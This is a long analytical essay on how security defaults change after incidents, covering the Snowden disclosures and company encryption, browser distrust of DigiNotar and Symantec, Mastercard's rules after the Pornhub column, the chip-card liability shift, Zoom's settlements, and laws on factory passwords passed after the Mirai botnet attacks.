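Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents describing the agency's surveillance programmes. Some of the first stories, in June 2013, covered PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from American technology companies under legal authority. Encryption in transit cannot prevent this kind of collection, because the company holds a readable copy of the data and must hand it over when legally ordered to.

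A story published on 30 October 2013 reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly tapped the cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres abroad (Los Angeles Times, *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo*, 2013). HTTPS protected an email on its way to Google, but Google then decrypted it and copied it between its own data centres unencrypted, a weakness that companies could fix. The digital rights group EFF concluded that the NSA had gone around the encryption because breaking it would have been harder.

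Several companies then changed their defaults. Each row of this table has the same incident, but the lag before the change ranges from five months to nearly three years.

| Change | Completed | Time since June 2013 | Earliest known plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google encrypts links between data centres | November 2013 | 5 months | 2012 |
| Yahoo Mail uses HTTPS by default | January 2014 | 7 months | October 2013 |
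| Yahoo encrypts links between data centres | 31 March 2014 | nearly 10 months | November 2013 |
| Apple's iOS 8 puts most data on the phone beyond Apple's reach | September 2014 | 15 months | Announced with the change |
| WhatsApp encrypts all messages end to end | April 2016 | 34 months | First stage in November 2014 |

Google was quickest because it had started first. HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from September 2013, reports that Google had approved the project in 2012, sped it up in June 2013, and expected to finish months ahead of schedule. Google therefore decided to hurry before the public learned of the tapped cables. In November, about a week after the report on the cables, Google's engineers announced that the traffic between data centres was now encrypted. Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*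 describes their posts as openly angry.

Yahoo is a better example of disclosures changing what a company did. More than three years after Gmail made HTTPS the default for webmail, Yahoo still had not. According to an NSA slide, the agency had collected 444,743 addresses from Yahoo, 105,068 from Hotmail and 33,697 from Gmail. *Security at the Mercy of Advertising* (Soltani, 2014) attributes the gap to Yahoo's lack of encryption. The services also differed in size and in where their users lived, so encryption may not account for all of the gap, but a thirteenfold difference from Gmail is hard to explain without it.

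In October 2013, Yahoo promised to make HTTPS the default for its email, and it did so in January 2014, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo switches on default HTTPS encryption for Yahoo Mail* (2014). In November 2013 it promised to encrypt the links between its data centres by the end of March, and The Next Web's *Yahoo fully encrypts traffic between data centers* (2014) confirmed that it met the deadline. Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, opened the November announcement by referring to six months of reports about government access to user data (reprinted in ITPro's *Yahoo steps up data encryption in light of NSA revelations*). Security advocates had also been pressing Yahoo, and their case became stronger once the public could see that the company with the weakest protection had lost the most data.

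Apple's motive is less certain. In iOS 8, the iPhone software it released in September 2014, a user's passcode protected photos, messages, contacts and notes, and Apple could not bypass it. Apple wrote that it could therefore no longer extract this data from a phone in response to a warrant. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union attributed the new policy to Snowden's revelations, in a New York Times story quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Says iOS 8 Update Keeps Data Private, Even From the Police* (2014). Soghoian was well informed but hardly neutral. He had drafted the researchers' letter to Google in 2009, and he is close to what Kingdon meant by a policy entrepreneur, because he had argued for default encryption for years and used each new incident to press for it. Apple's own statement began "Unlike our competitors", which suggests that it saw privacy as a selling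 point, and Snowden's revelations had probably made privacy a stronger one.

The new protection covered data on the phone but not in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, as Time's *Apple* (2014) noted. The Intercept (2014) warned that this still left users' data exposed in most cases. If an iPhone backed up to iCloud, Apple could read the copy and hand it over.

WhatsApp went further than any of these companies. In November 2014 it began encrypting messages between Android phones end to end, using a protocol from Open Whisper Systems, the small group behind Signal. In April 2016 it extended this to every user and every kind of message, including group chats and calls. More than a billion people now had encryption that they could not turn off and that most had never asked for. The link to Snowden's disclosures is less direct here than at Yahoo. They increased public interest in private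 messaging, but WhatsApp also needed an existing protocol that would work on cheap phones.

### Android's retreat

Google announced in September 2014 that Android phones would also encrypt their storage by default, starting with Android 5.0 (Lollipop). By March 2015 it had withdrawn the requirement, citing "performance issues", according to Android Authority's *Google no longer requiring OEMs to encrypt Lollipop-running devices by default* (2015). Encryption could slow a device's storage by more than 80 percent, according to TechSpot. Google's own Nexus 6 and Nexus 9 kept encryption on, but other manufacturers' new phones, including the 2015 Moto E, shipped with it off. Google's revised rules for manufacturers only recommended encryption by default, though Google said future versions would probably require it, according to AppleInsider's *Google postpones iOS 8 style full disk encryption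 of Android devices*.

Apple and Google had faced the same disclosures and made nearly the same promise within days of each other. Apple designed both the phone and its chips, and had built in circuits that encrypt data quickly. Google had to set one rule for many manufacturers, some of which sold very cheap phones with slow processors. It could not change the hardware in phones that weren't ready for default encryption. Later in 2015 it restored the requirement in Android 6.0, but only for phones that could encrypt data fast enough.

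### How the rest of the web adopted HTTPS

Google, Facebook and Yahoo could each encrypt their own websites, but millions of other site owners also had to encrypt theirs. Encryption in transit still spread quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020, depending on the operating system.

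HTTPS spread partly because certificates became free and easier to renew. A website needs a certificate, a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, to use HTTPS. Owners once had to buy certificates and renew them by hand, which put off small shops and hobbyists. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates and software that renews them automatically. Browser makers also put pressure on sites that did not use HTTPS. From 2018, Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", so a shop that had not switched risked scaring off customers. Both changes happened within the same few years, so the adoption figures cannot show how much each contributed.

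After 2020, the share of page loads using HTTPS hardly changed. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic came from private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are still hard to obtain. Excluding private addresses, HTTPS covered 97 to more than 99 percent of page loads, depending on the operating system. Thompson and colleagues were still concerned about the rest, since an attacker needs only one unencrypted page to send malicious content to a victim. Many of these unencrypted pages redirect the browser to an encrypted one so quickly that the user never sees the label.

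Google therefore decided that Chrome should ask before opening an unencrypted public website. This had been an optional setting since 2022, and in 2025 Google turned it on for a small share of users to see how much the warnings would bother them. Half of them saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three. The setting became the default with Chrome 154, released on 22 September 2026 (窓の杜, 2026). On 21 October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it covered all users. Chrome is still not an HTTPS-only browser, because users can click through the warning or turn the setting off, and private addresses are exempt.

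No hack or leak preceded this change. Google mentioned that attackers had used unencrypted pages against targeted victims, but it attributed the timing to high adoption of encryption, which made warnings rare enough to tolerate. A company can evidently change a default without an incident when it alone controls the setting and the disruption has become small enough. Google still took four years to turn the option into the default.

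### Pressure in the other direction

In October 2014, a month after the release of iOS 8, FBI director James Comey warned in his Brookings Institution speech *Going Dark* (2014) that the police were losing access to evidence they had a legal right to collect. FedScoop reported that his examples included missed chances to catch child predators, violent criminals and terrorists. Brookings's event summary, also titled *Going Dark* (2014), identifies default encryption settings as a particular worry. The emphasis on defaults makes sense because careful criminals could already encrypt their phones, and default encryption extended that protection to careless ones.

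A terrorist attack soon tested this argument. In December 2015, a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered one attacker's locked iPhone. In February 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode as many times as it needed. Apple refused, arguing that the same software would endanger other iPhones. In March, the FBI dropped the case because an outside party had found a way into the phone. The attack had many visible victims, and officials could name a single obstacle, but the default did not change. The government needed Apple to build the remedy against its will, and it was unclear whether the general law from 1789 that the government relied on gave it the power to compel the company.

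A workaround for a single phone is less of an answer to the child-safety argument. Platforms that can read messages compare the images in them with databases of known abuse material and report matches, which can lead the police to children whom nobody else has noticed. Under end-to-end encryption, the platform cannot make this comparison on its own servers. User reports and patterns of suspicious behaviour still provide leads, but a child may be too frightened to report an abuser. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photos on the phone before they reached iCloud. Researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple use the tool to search for other material, such as political images, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

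People on both sides want to catch abusers and keep out spies, but they disagree largely about whether a company can build a means of access that only the police will use. Past experience is discouraging. After the Aurora intrusion, reports suggested that the attackers had abused Google's system for answering legal demands for data. *Google, China, and Lawful Intercept* compares this with the "Athens Affair", in which unknown people used a phone network's wiretapping equipment to listen to calls in Athens. The paper treats the danger of such systems as settled, but leaves open whether they do more harm than the crimes they help to solve.

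An intrusion disclosed in autumn 2024 strengthened the security case for encryption. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In December, CISA officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, and the agency's written guidance told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted apps. The FBI also recommended encryption, but only if it was "responsibly managed", its term for encryption that a company can unlock for a court. The officials' position had changed considerably since Comey's speech, but people still had to choose to follow the advice. Phone companies, and anyone who had broken into their systems, could still read standard text messages.

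Two months later, in February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had taken the opposite approach and secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, a setting introduced in 2022 that closes the gap left by iOS 8 by encrypting iCloud backups and photos end to end. Apple responded by withdrawing the setting from new users in Britain. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users' data. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 already allowed the British government to issue such orders, so it did not need an incident to prompt them.

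Advanced Data Protection was easier to withdraw because it was optional, and most iPhone owners had never turned it on. Instagram's end-to-end encrypted messages were optional too. In March 2026 its owner, Meta, announced that it would discontinue them from 8 May. Meta said very few people had used them and directed anyone who still wanted encryption to WhatsApp, where it is the default.

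## How browsers and card networks impose rules on firms that depend on them

Google had no legal authority over the websites that Chrome labelled "Not secure", but it could still change how their owners ran them. Visa and Mastercard have similar power over shops. Gatekeepers like these can make a rule binding without legislation, because any firm that refuses loses access to customers. They can also change the practices of thousands of firms at once, which no single platform can do by changing its own settings.

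### DigiNotar

Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates that HTTPS depends on. An authority checks that the applicant controls the web address and then signs the certificate with a secret key. Every browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If a site's certificate comes from an authority on the list, the page opens normally. Otherwise the visitor sees a full-page warning. Few website owners would buy a certificate that triggers the warning in even one major browser, so an authority can sell very few certificates once a major browser removes it from the list.

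*Certificate Transparency*, by the Google engineer Ben Laurie, explains a serious weakness in the certificate system. Browsers trusted several hundred certificate authorities, and any of them could issue a certificate for any web address. An intruder who broke into the smallest one could therefore forge a certificate for Google.

In July 2011, an intruder issued false certificates through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip*, the investigation report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), identified 531 of them. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for Google's addresses. In August an attacker used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 Google users, almost all of them in Iran. The public learned of the attack on 28 August, when an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google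 support forum about a warning in Chrome.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, heard the next day and announced at once that it would stop trusting DigiNotar. According to Nightingale's *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate* (2011), it released the update on 30 August, so the platform lag was two days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year Comodo, a larger authority, had also issued false certificates, but it reported them immediately, and Mozilla blocked only those certificates. This difference in treatment gives other authorities a reason to report false certificates they issue.

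Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, at the Dutch government's request, but withdrew the exemption after an audit changed the government's mind. According to Laurie, the loss of trust stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market. The Dutch telecoms regulator removed DigiNotar from its register on 14 September, 15 days after the Firefox update, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

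### Public logs and the removal of Symantec

Browser makers could remove DigiNotar quickly because they already controlled the list of trusted authorities. They had no ready fix for the larger problem that an authority could issue a false certificate without the website's owner finding out. Three months after the attack, ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a blog post by a Google engineer working with Laurie, outlined a solution. Authorities would enter every certificate in a public log, and browsers would reject any certificate without proof of logging. A thief might still obtain a false certificate, but could not use it without leaving a record that the website's owner could see.

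The log also has to be hard to falsify. Its operator runs each certificate through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the certificate changes. The operator then combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint stands for the whole log. Anyone who alters or deletes an old entry changes that final fingerprint. To prove that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one, the operator needs only about 20 neighbouring fingerprints. Waiting for this proof could delay each certificate by hours, so the operator immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time. The authority usually puts that promise inside the certificate.

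At first, from January 2015, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, a small group for which the authority also checks the company's identity. Even this limited rule revealed a problem at Symantec, one of the largest authorities, which also owned the Thawte, VeriSign and GeoTrust brands. On 14 September 2015 Thawte issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Google found it in the logs and disclosed it four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015).

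Symantec traced the certificate to internal testing and reported 23 such test certificates. Google then found several more in the logs within a few minutes. After another audit, Symantec admitted to 164 more, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) announced that Symantec would have to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016.

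In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla discussion list drew attention to more questionable Symantec certificates. Symantec turned out to have let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. In March, Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and that no consumers had been harmed. The figures differ because Google counted certificates that nobody could vouch for, whereas Symantec counted only those with a proven fault.

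Google could not remove Symantec overnight as Mozilla had removed DigiNotar. Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates in early 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42 percent of Firefox's certificate checks. After a sudden removal, warnings would have appeared on so many sites that people would have learned to ignore them. Google also expected users to blame the browser if only one browser showed the warning. Under its final plan, *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would stop trusting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October.

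By then, Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert, which agreed to pay about $950 million and a stake of roughly 30 percent in its own business (Symantec, 2017). DigiNotar, by contrast, had gone bankrupt within about three weeks. Symantec's size gave it time to find a buyer, but the cases also differed in that DigiNotar had concealed an attack that put people in danger.

Google had meanwhile decided to extend the logging rule to every certificate authority. It postponed the start from October 2017 to April 2018 to give other browsers time to prepare (Sleevi, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, 2017). The rule covers certificates issued after 30 April 2018, but Chrome did not show warnings until version 68 in July (The SSL Store, *Just Kidding*, 2018).

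| Incident became public | Browser's rule | Time to announcement | Time until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 28 August 2011 | Firefox stops trusting DigiNotar | 1 day | 2 days |
| DigiNotar, 28 August 2011 | Chrome requires logging of all new certificates | 62 months | 80 months |
| Symantec, 18 September 2015 | Chrome requires logging of Symantec's new certificates | 40 days | 8 months |
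| Symantec, 19 January 2017 | Chrome stops trusting Symantec's old system | 6 months | 21 months |

So a gatekeeper can be as slow as a legislature when it has to invent the protection first or when the firm it wants to discipline is very large. The process has become even faster for small firms. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had created eight keys so badly that anyone could work them out. Google blocked them without users having to update or restart Chrome, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), published three days after the report. eMudhra then announced that it would leave the worldwide certificate business. Google is restricting eMudhra's remaining certificates anyway because the firm did not convincingly answer questions about its other keys, according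 to Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

Browser makers can also act before an incident. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027. Google cited "emerging attacks" rather than any break-in, and gave website owners 102 days to replace affected certificates.

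### Pornhub and the card networks

In December 2020, anyone could upload a video to Pornhub, a free pornography site, without proving who they were or that the people in it had consented. In the New York Times column *The Children of Pornhub*, Kristof (2020) described videos of rape and of children on the site, which had 3.5 billion visits a month. He proposed that only verified users be allowed to upload, and asked why card companies still did business with Pornhub.

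| December 2020 | Event | Days since the column |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4th | The New York Times publishes the column | 0 |
| Sunday 6th | Newspapers report that Visa and Mastercard are investigating | 2 |
| Tuesday 8th | Pornhub bans uploads by unverified users and most downloads | 4 |
| Thursday 10th | Mastercard ends card payments on Pornhub and Visa suspends them | 6 |
| Monday 14th | Pornhub takes down videos from unverified users | 10 |

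The last step, a mass removal, cut Pornhub from more than 13 million videos to fewer than 5 million. The case had identifiable victims, a missing control that the column had identified, and a ready fix, because Pornhub already verified the performers it paid. Those conditions alone might have led to the upload ban. But Visa had already warned that Pornhub could lose its payments, according to The Independent (2020), so the ban does not show what the company would have done without that pressure. Pornhub carried out the mass removal only after the card networks had cut it off, although National Catholic Register's *Pornography profiteer faces a reckoning* describes the removal as a response to the column.

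The card networks did not restore payments on Pornhub after its concessions. Later that month Visa let some of the parent company's other sites, which showed professionally made films, accept its cards again, but not Pornhub.

Mastercard then turned its response to one website into a rule for the whole industry. It announced the rule on 14 April 2021, a little over four months after the column, and put it into effect on 15 October. *Mastercard now requires merchants to show 'documented consent' for adult content* (Patriquin, 2021) linked the rule to the Pornhub controversy. Adult sites have to verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads a video or appears in one, review material before publishing it, and handle complaints.

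Mastercard enforces the rule through the banks that process the sites' payments. Each bank must certify that its customer has effective controls, according to Mastercard's *Protecting our network, protecting you*. A bank has little reason to risk its place in the network for one adult website, so it may well apply the rule more strictly than Mastercard intended. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell the checks that such rules require, suggests in *Mastercard Specialty Merchant Requirements drive Age Verification* that a multinational company can have far more power than almost any national government.

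### Chip cards and the 2015 liability shift

Card networks can also change behaviour by deciding who pays for fraud. The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time a shop reads it, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copied data can't be used to make a working duplicate. In December 2013, Target, a large retailer, confirmed that thieves had taken data from about 40 million cards. European shops had used chips for years by then, but most American shops still swiped the stripe.

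In August 2011, Visa announced its plan for the American switch to chip cards, 28 months before the Target breach with which accounts of the switch often begin. The deadline stayed at October 2015 after the breach. The breach probably made shops and banks prepare faster, and Target itself brought forward a $100 million chip programme. But the breach did not cause the rule, so there is no lag between the two to measure.

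If a thief bought a television with a copied card before October 2015, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss, so a shop that paid for a chip reader was mostly saving the bank's money. From that month, the shop bore the loss if the real card had a chip and the shop could read only the stripe. If the shop had a chip reader but the bank had not put a chip on the card, the bank still bore the loss. Each side could now avoid the loss by upgrading its own equipment, though a bakery that rarely saw a fake card could decide that a new reader was not worth buying.

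Most American shops upgraded to accept chip cards. Visa counted 392,000 business locations that accepted them in September 2015 and 3.7 million, about 80 percent of storefronts, by mid-2019. In March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards at the businesses that had upgraded were 87 percent lower than in September 2015.

That is a very large fall, but it excludes shops that had not upgraded, where thieves could still use copied cards. Criminals also moved online, where a shop cannot read the chip. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore did not fall in the first full year after the shift, though the chip accounts for only part of the rise in remote fraud because online shopping was already growing.

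### Due process and overreach

A reader commenting on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement accused Mozilla of acting as judge, jury and executioner, and argued that innocent customers deserved an outside hearing. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That is a fair answer for a single browser in an emergency, but it is weaker once the other browser makers reach the same decision, as they did within days, because users can no longer avoid the decision by switching.

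Google handled Symantec more openly, publishing its proposal and inviting comments. One website owner objected to "screwing over 30,000+ innocent bystanders", and others complained that the timetable was confusing. Google wrote that the final plan was simpler and gave website owners until April 2018 rather than August 2017. Google still made the decision alone, but people could see its evidence and persuade it to change the dates.

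Performers on adult sites had no such forum. They have no contract with Mastercard, and they lose income when a site closes or a bank refuses its business. In *How Mastercard's New Policy Violates Sex Workers' Rights*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to the review of all material before publication and to a ban on certain search terms. In August 2023, nearly two years after the rule took effect, the ACLU and a coalition of other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argued that the rule was an unfair business practice with no demonstrable benefit. The rule may still have prevented some abuse, but a public regulator would normally have had to set out its evidence before imposing such burdens.

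The ACLU of Delaware adds that the rule covers only sites with adult content, although abuse material appears on all kinds of sites. In 2020, the American clearing house for reports of this material received about 20 million from Facebook and about 13,000 from Pornhub's parent company. These figures show that the problem extends well beyond the sites Mastercard chose to regulate, but they cannot show which site had more abuse because they partly reflect how hard each company looked for it.

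The choice of target also depended heavily on one newspaper columnist, Nicholas Kristof. The New Republic points out that he had earlier promoted an anti-trafficking foundation whose stories of abuse were allegedly invented. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed illegal material on Pornhub, so its decision did not rest on the column alone, but outsiders could not examine its findings.

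### The gatekeeper's own interest

The card networks had handled Pornhub's payments for years before the column, and PayPal had already stopped paying its performers in 2019. The change in December 2020 was mainly that being associated with the site became more damaging to Visa and Mastercard. Legal risk later had a similar effect. *The New Pornography Wars* recounts that thirty-four plaintiffs sued Pornhub's owner and Visa in June 2021. In July 2022 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against Visa. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard suspended payments for advertising on the owner's sites, a source of income they had left alone since 2020.

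Google had interests of its own in the Symantec case. It had set up a certificate authority in January 2017, so it was judging a firm in a business it had just entered. Its plan also exempted a few independently run authorities that relied on Symantec's signature, including one of Google's. The exemption was technically sound, because Symantec did not operate those authorities.

The chip-card rule also suited the companies that wrote it. Retailers had asked for PINs, but most American banks issued chip cards that needed only a signature, which did little to stop someone using a stolen card. In 2016 two Florida shops sued the card networks, saying that they had bought chip readers in time but had to bear fraud losses while they waited for the card industry to certify the readers. The networks gave more time to petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, postponing their deadline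 from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021. Thieves could go on using copied cards at the pumps that still read only the stripe.

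## How regulators and legislatures make a default binding

Card networks and browser makers can relax their own rules whenever they like, as Visa and Mastercard did for petrol stations. A government can make a protection harder to withdraw. A regulator can use its existing powers to impose an order on a single company, often within months. A legislature can pass a statute that covers every company selling a certain kind of product, but this usually takes years. Regulators used orders and agreements to bind the video-meeting company Zoom in 2020. Legislatures passed statutes after the Mirai attacks of 2016, in which criminals took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers.

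### Zoom's agreement and consent order

Zoom had sold its service mainly to businesses, whose technical staff could adjust the settings. After the coronavirus closed offices and schools, daily participation in Zoom meetings rose from about 10 million in January 2020 to about 200 million in March, according to the New York Attorney General's *Letter Agreement between Zoom and the NYAG* (2020). Many of the new users were families and teachers with no technical staff. Strangers began joining their meetings uninvited, some to harass people over their race, gender or religion, a practice the press called "Zoombombing".

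Zoom already had two features that could keep strangers out: meeting passwords and waiting rooms, where guests stay until the host admits them. On 3 April, Zoom (2020) emailed customers to say that both would be on by default from 5 April. The reports had spread during March, so the platform lag was about five weeks at most. When it announced version 5.0 on 22 April, Zoom (2020) said the password default covered most customers, and the waiting-room default covered schools, free accounts and the smallest paid accounts. Passwords became a mandated default for free accounts on 9 May, about five weeks after they were first turned on by default, and those users then needed one for every meeting, according to Engadget's *Zoom updates further prevent zoombombing*.

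New York's attorney general had meanwhile opened an investigation into Zoom. In a letter agreement dated 7 May, she accepted promises from the company instead of starting formal proceedings. Among other things, Zoom promised to keep requiring a password or a waiting room by default on free accounts and on accounts that schools use to teach children. The rule that Zoom introduced two days later was stricter, because the agreement accepted either feature and did not cover business customers. But under the agreement, Zoom could no longer drop the protection once press coverage faded.

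Zoom's agreement with the New York attorney general was still a fairly weak commitment. She imposed no civil penalty, and she could cancel the agreement if Zoom had misled her investigators, according to *Zoom Reaches Agreement with New York Attorney General to Resolve Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The agreement's force came mostly from the threat of the case she had chosen not to bring.

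A consent order, like the one that bound Ring from 2023, is stronger. The company agrees to settlement terms, and the regulator issues them as a legal order. The company avoids a trial and usually does not have to admit the charges. In exchange, the regulator can seek a fine if the company later breaks the order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, announced such a settlement with Zoom in November 2020. The public had until 14 December to comment, according to the FTC's *Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020). After receiving 12 comments, the FTC made the order final on 19 January 2021 by three votes to two. The FTC said when it announced the settlement that Zoom could be fined up to $43,280 for each violation.

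The FTC's *Decision and Order* mostly governs how Zoom manages security:

- Zoom had 60 days to set up a written security programme, under which trained staff review every software update before release and scan the company's networks for weaknesses at least once a quarter.
- An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, examines the programme after its first 180 days and then every two years.
- A senior manager certifies each year that Zoom is complying.
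- Zoom must report certain data breaches to the FTC within 30 days of discovering them.

The order against Zoom lasts until at least January 2041, and longer if the government goes to court over a violation. But it does not require meeting passwords or waiting rooms. Its definition of a reportable breach also excludes cases where somebody got in with a link or password that the host had distributed, which was a common way into other people's meetings. The only default it sets is that Zoom must give random names to recordings that users save on their own computers, presumably so that strangers cannot find them online by searching for a standard name.

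The order omits the meeting settings because the FTC charged Zoom with other faults. According to the complaint, Zoom had falsely claimed since at least 2016 that its meetings were end-to-end encrypted, and in 2018 it had secretly installed software on Mac computers that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser. Apple removed that software in July 2019, eight months before the meeting intrusions. A regulator using existing powers can act only against conduct that existing law covers. The FTC enforces a law against deceptive and unfair practices, and a false claim about encryption fits that law more easily than a permissive meeting setting does. The ten months between Zoombombing and the order therefore should not count as the time the law took to respond to Zoombombing.

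*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2021) objected that the settlement did not do enough to ensure people could trust Zoom with private conversations. A more specific order would have protected the new meeting defaults, but it could have become outdated over 20 years, as a requirement to send login codes by text message would have. A general programme with outside assessments can adapt to new threats, but it lets Zoom choose most of the settings.

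### Mirai and the factory passwords

Regulators could negotiate with Zoom because one company controlled the setting, but dozens of manufacturers made the devices that Mirai took over. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that attackers control remotely. It spread among internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which shipped with the same username and password on every unit.

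*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how Mirai spread. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and insecure service. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs drawn at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the device reported it to the attackers' server, and a second program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then began searching for others.

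Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. During September, the number of infected devices levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. The attackers could order the infected devices to send traffic to one target until it stopped working. On 21 September they attacked Krebs on Security, a journalist's blog, with 623 gigabits of data per second. On 21 October they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter for hours. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* concludes that the attackers were probably aiming at gaming services and disrupted the famous websites unintentionally.

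The victims and the missing control were easy to identify, but the victims had not bought the vulnerable devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 percent of infections in September, while most of the targets were in the United States. A hijacked camera in Bogotá could keep recording, so its owner had little reason to complain and its manufacturer lost few sales. Zoom's weak default harmed its own customers, who could leave. Most device makers faced no such pressure, which is a strong argument for a law.

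A company that could reach many devices could act without waiting for a law. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent between September 2016 and February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues interpret this and similar falls as a sign that some internet providers had intervened. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely, and it repaired them soon after an attack in November 2016.

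That attack also shows the limits of better passwords. Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, after a new version began exploiting a software flaw in home routers as well as guessing passwords. A ban on shared factory passwords would have blocked the method used in the first wave but not the one added later. Antonakakis and colleagues call random passwords "a first step" and also recommend automatic updates and closing unneeded network services by default.

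### How long three legislatures took

The attack on Dyn is the best starting point for measuring the legal lag, because it brought Mirai to wide public attention. Measuring from the first public reports, at the end of August 2016, would add nearly two months to each figure.

| Law | Months from the attack to the bill or proposal | Further months to adoption | Further months until the main duties apply | Total |
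|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327 | 4 | 19 | 15 | 38 |
| UK product security regime | 61 | 12 | 17 | 90 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 71 | 25 | 38 | 134 |

Adoption therefore took about 23 months in California, 73 in Britain and 96 in the European Union. California was much faster mainly because a senator introduced a bill within four months, while British and European officials spent five or six years on other steps first. California also adopted the narrowest of the three laws.

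Its bill began as the "Teddy Bear and Toaster" bill on 13 February 2017, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy. Mirai was only one of the reasons for it. CDT (2017), a digital rights group, cited the outages in its letter of support, but Common Sense Media's *No excuses* (2017) focused more on toys and other devices that record children. At that stage, the bill would also have required companies to tell families what a device could collect and to give them control over it. The Security Industry Association (2017), which represents about 800 companies, objected that the bill would heavily burden manufacturers and sellers.

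The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires every connected device sold in the state to have "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside their local network meets this standard if the manufacturer gives each unit its own password or makes the buyer set a new login before first use. Legislators amended the bill five times, and Keller and Heckman's *California Enacts First IoT Cybersecurity Law* describes the revision as substantial. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020.

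The second option removes the factory password without guaranteeing a strong replacement. The law sets no minimum strength, so a buyer could choose "12345", which was on Mirai's list. It also doesn't mention software updates. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the law, so buyers cannot sue under it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* notes that the law names no specific penalties. To fine a manufacturer, an official would have to find a penalty elsewhere in state law, so SB 327 is less clearly binding than the British and European rules.

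### From a voluntary code to law

Britain took a longer route, starting in 2018 with a voluntary government code of practice for makers of connected devices. The government then led work on a technical standard based on the code, according to the trade association techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. ETSI, a European standards body, published the standard in 2020 as EN 303 645. A code can contain a simple instruction not to use default passwords, but a standard has to specify what counts as one, whether a pattern such as the device's serial number is acceptable, and how a laboratory can check. Manufacturers can follow the same standard in many countries, so they don't have to design a separate device for each market.

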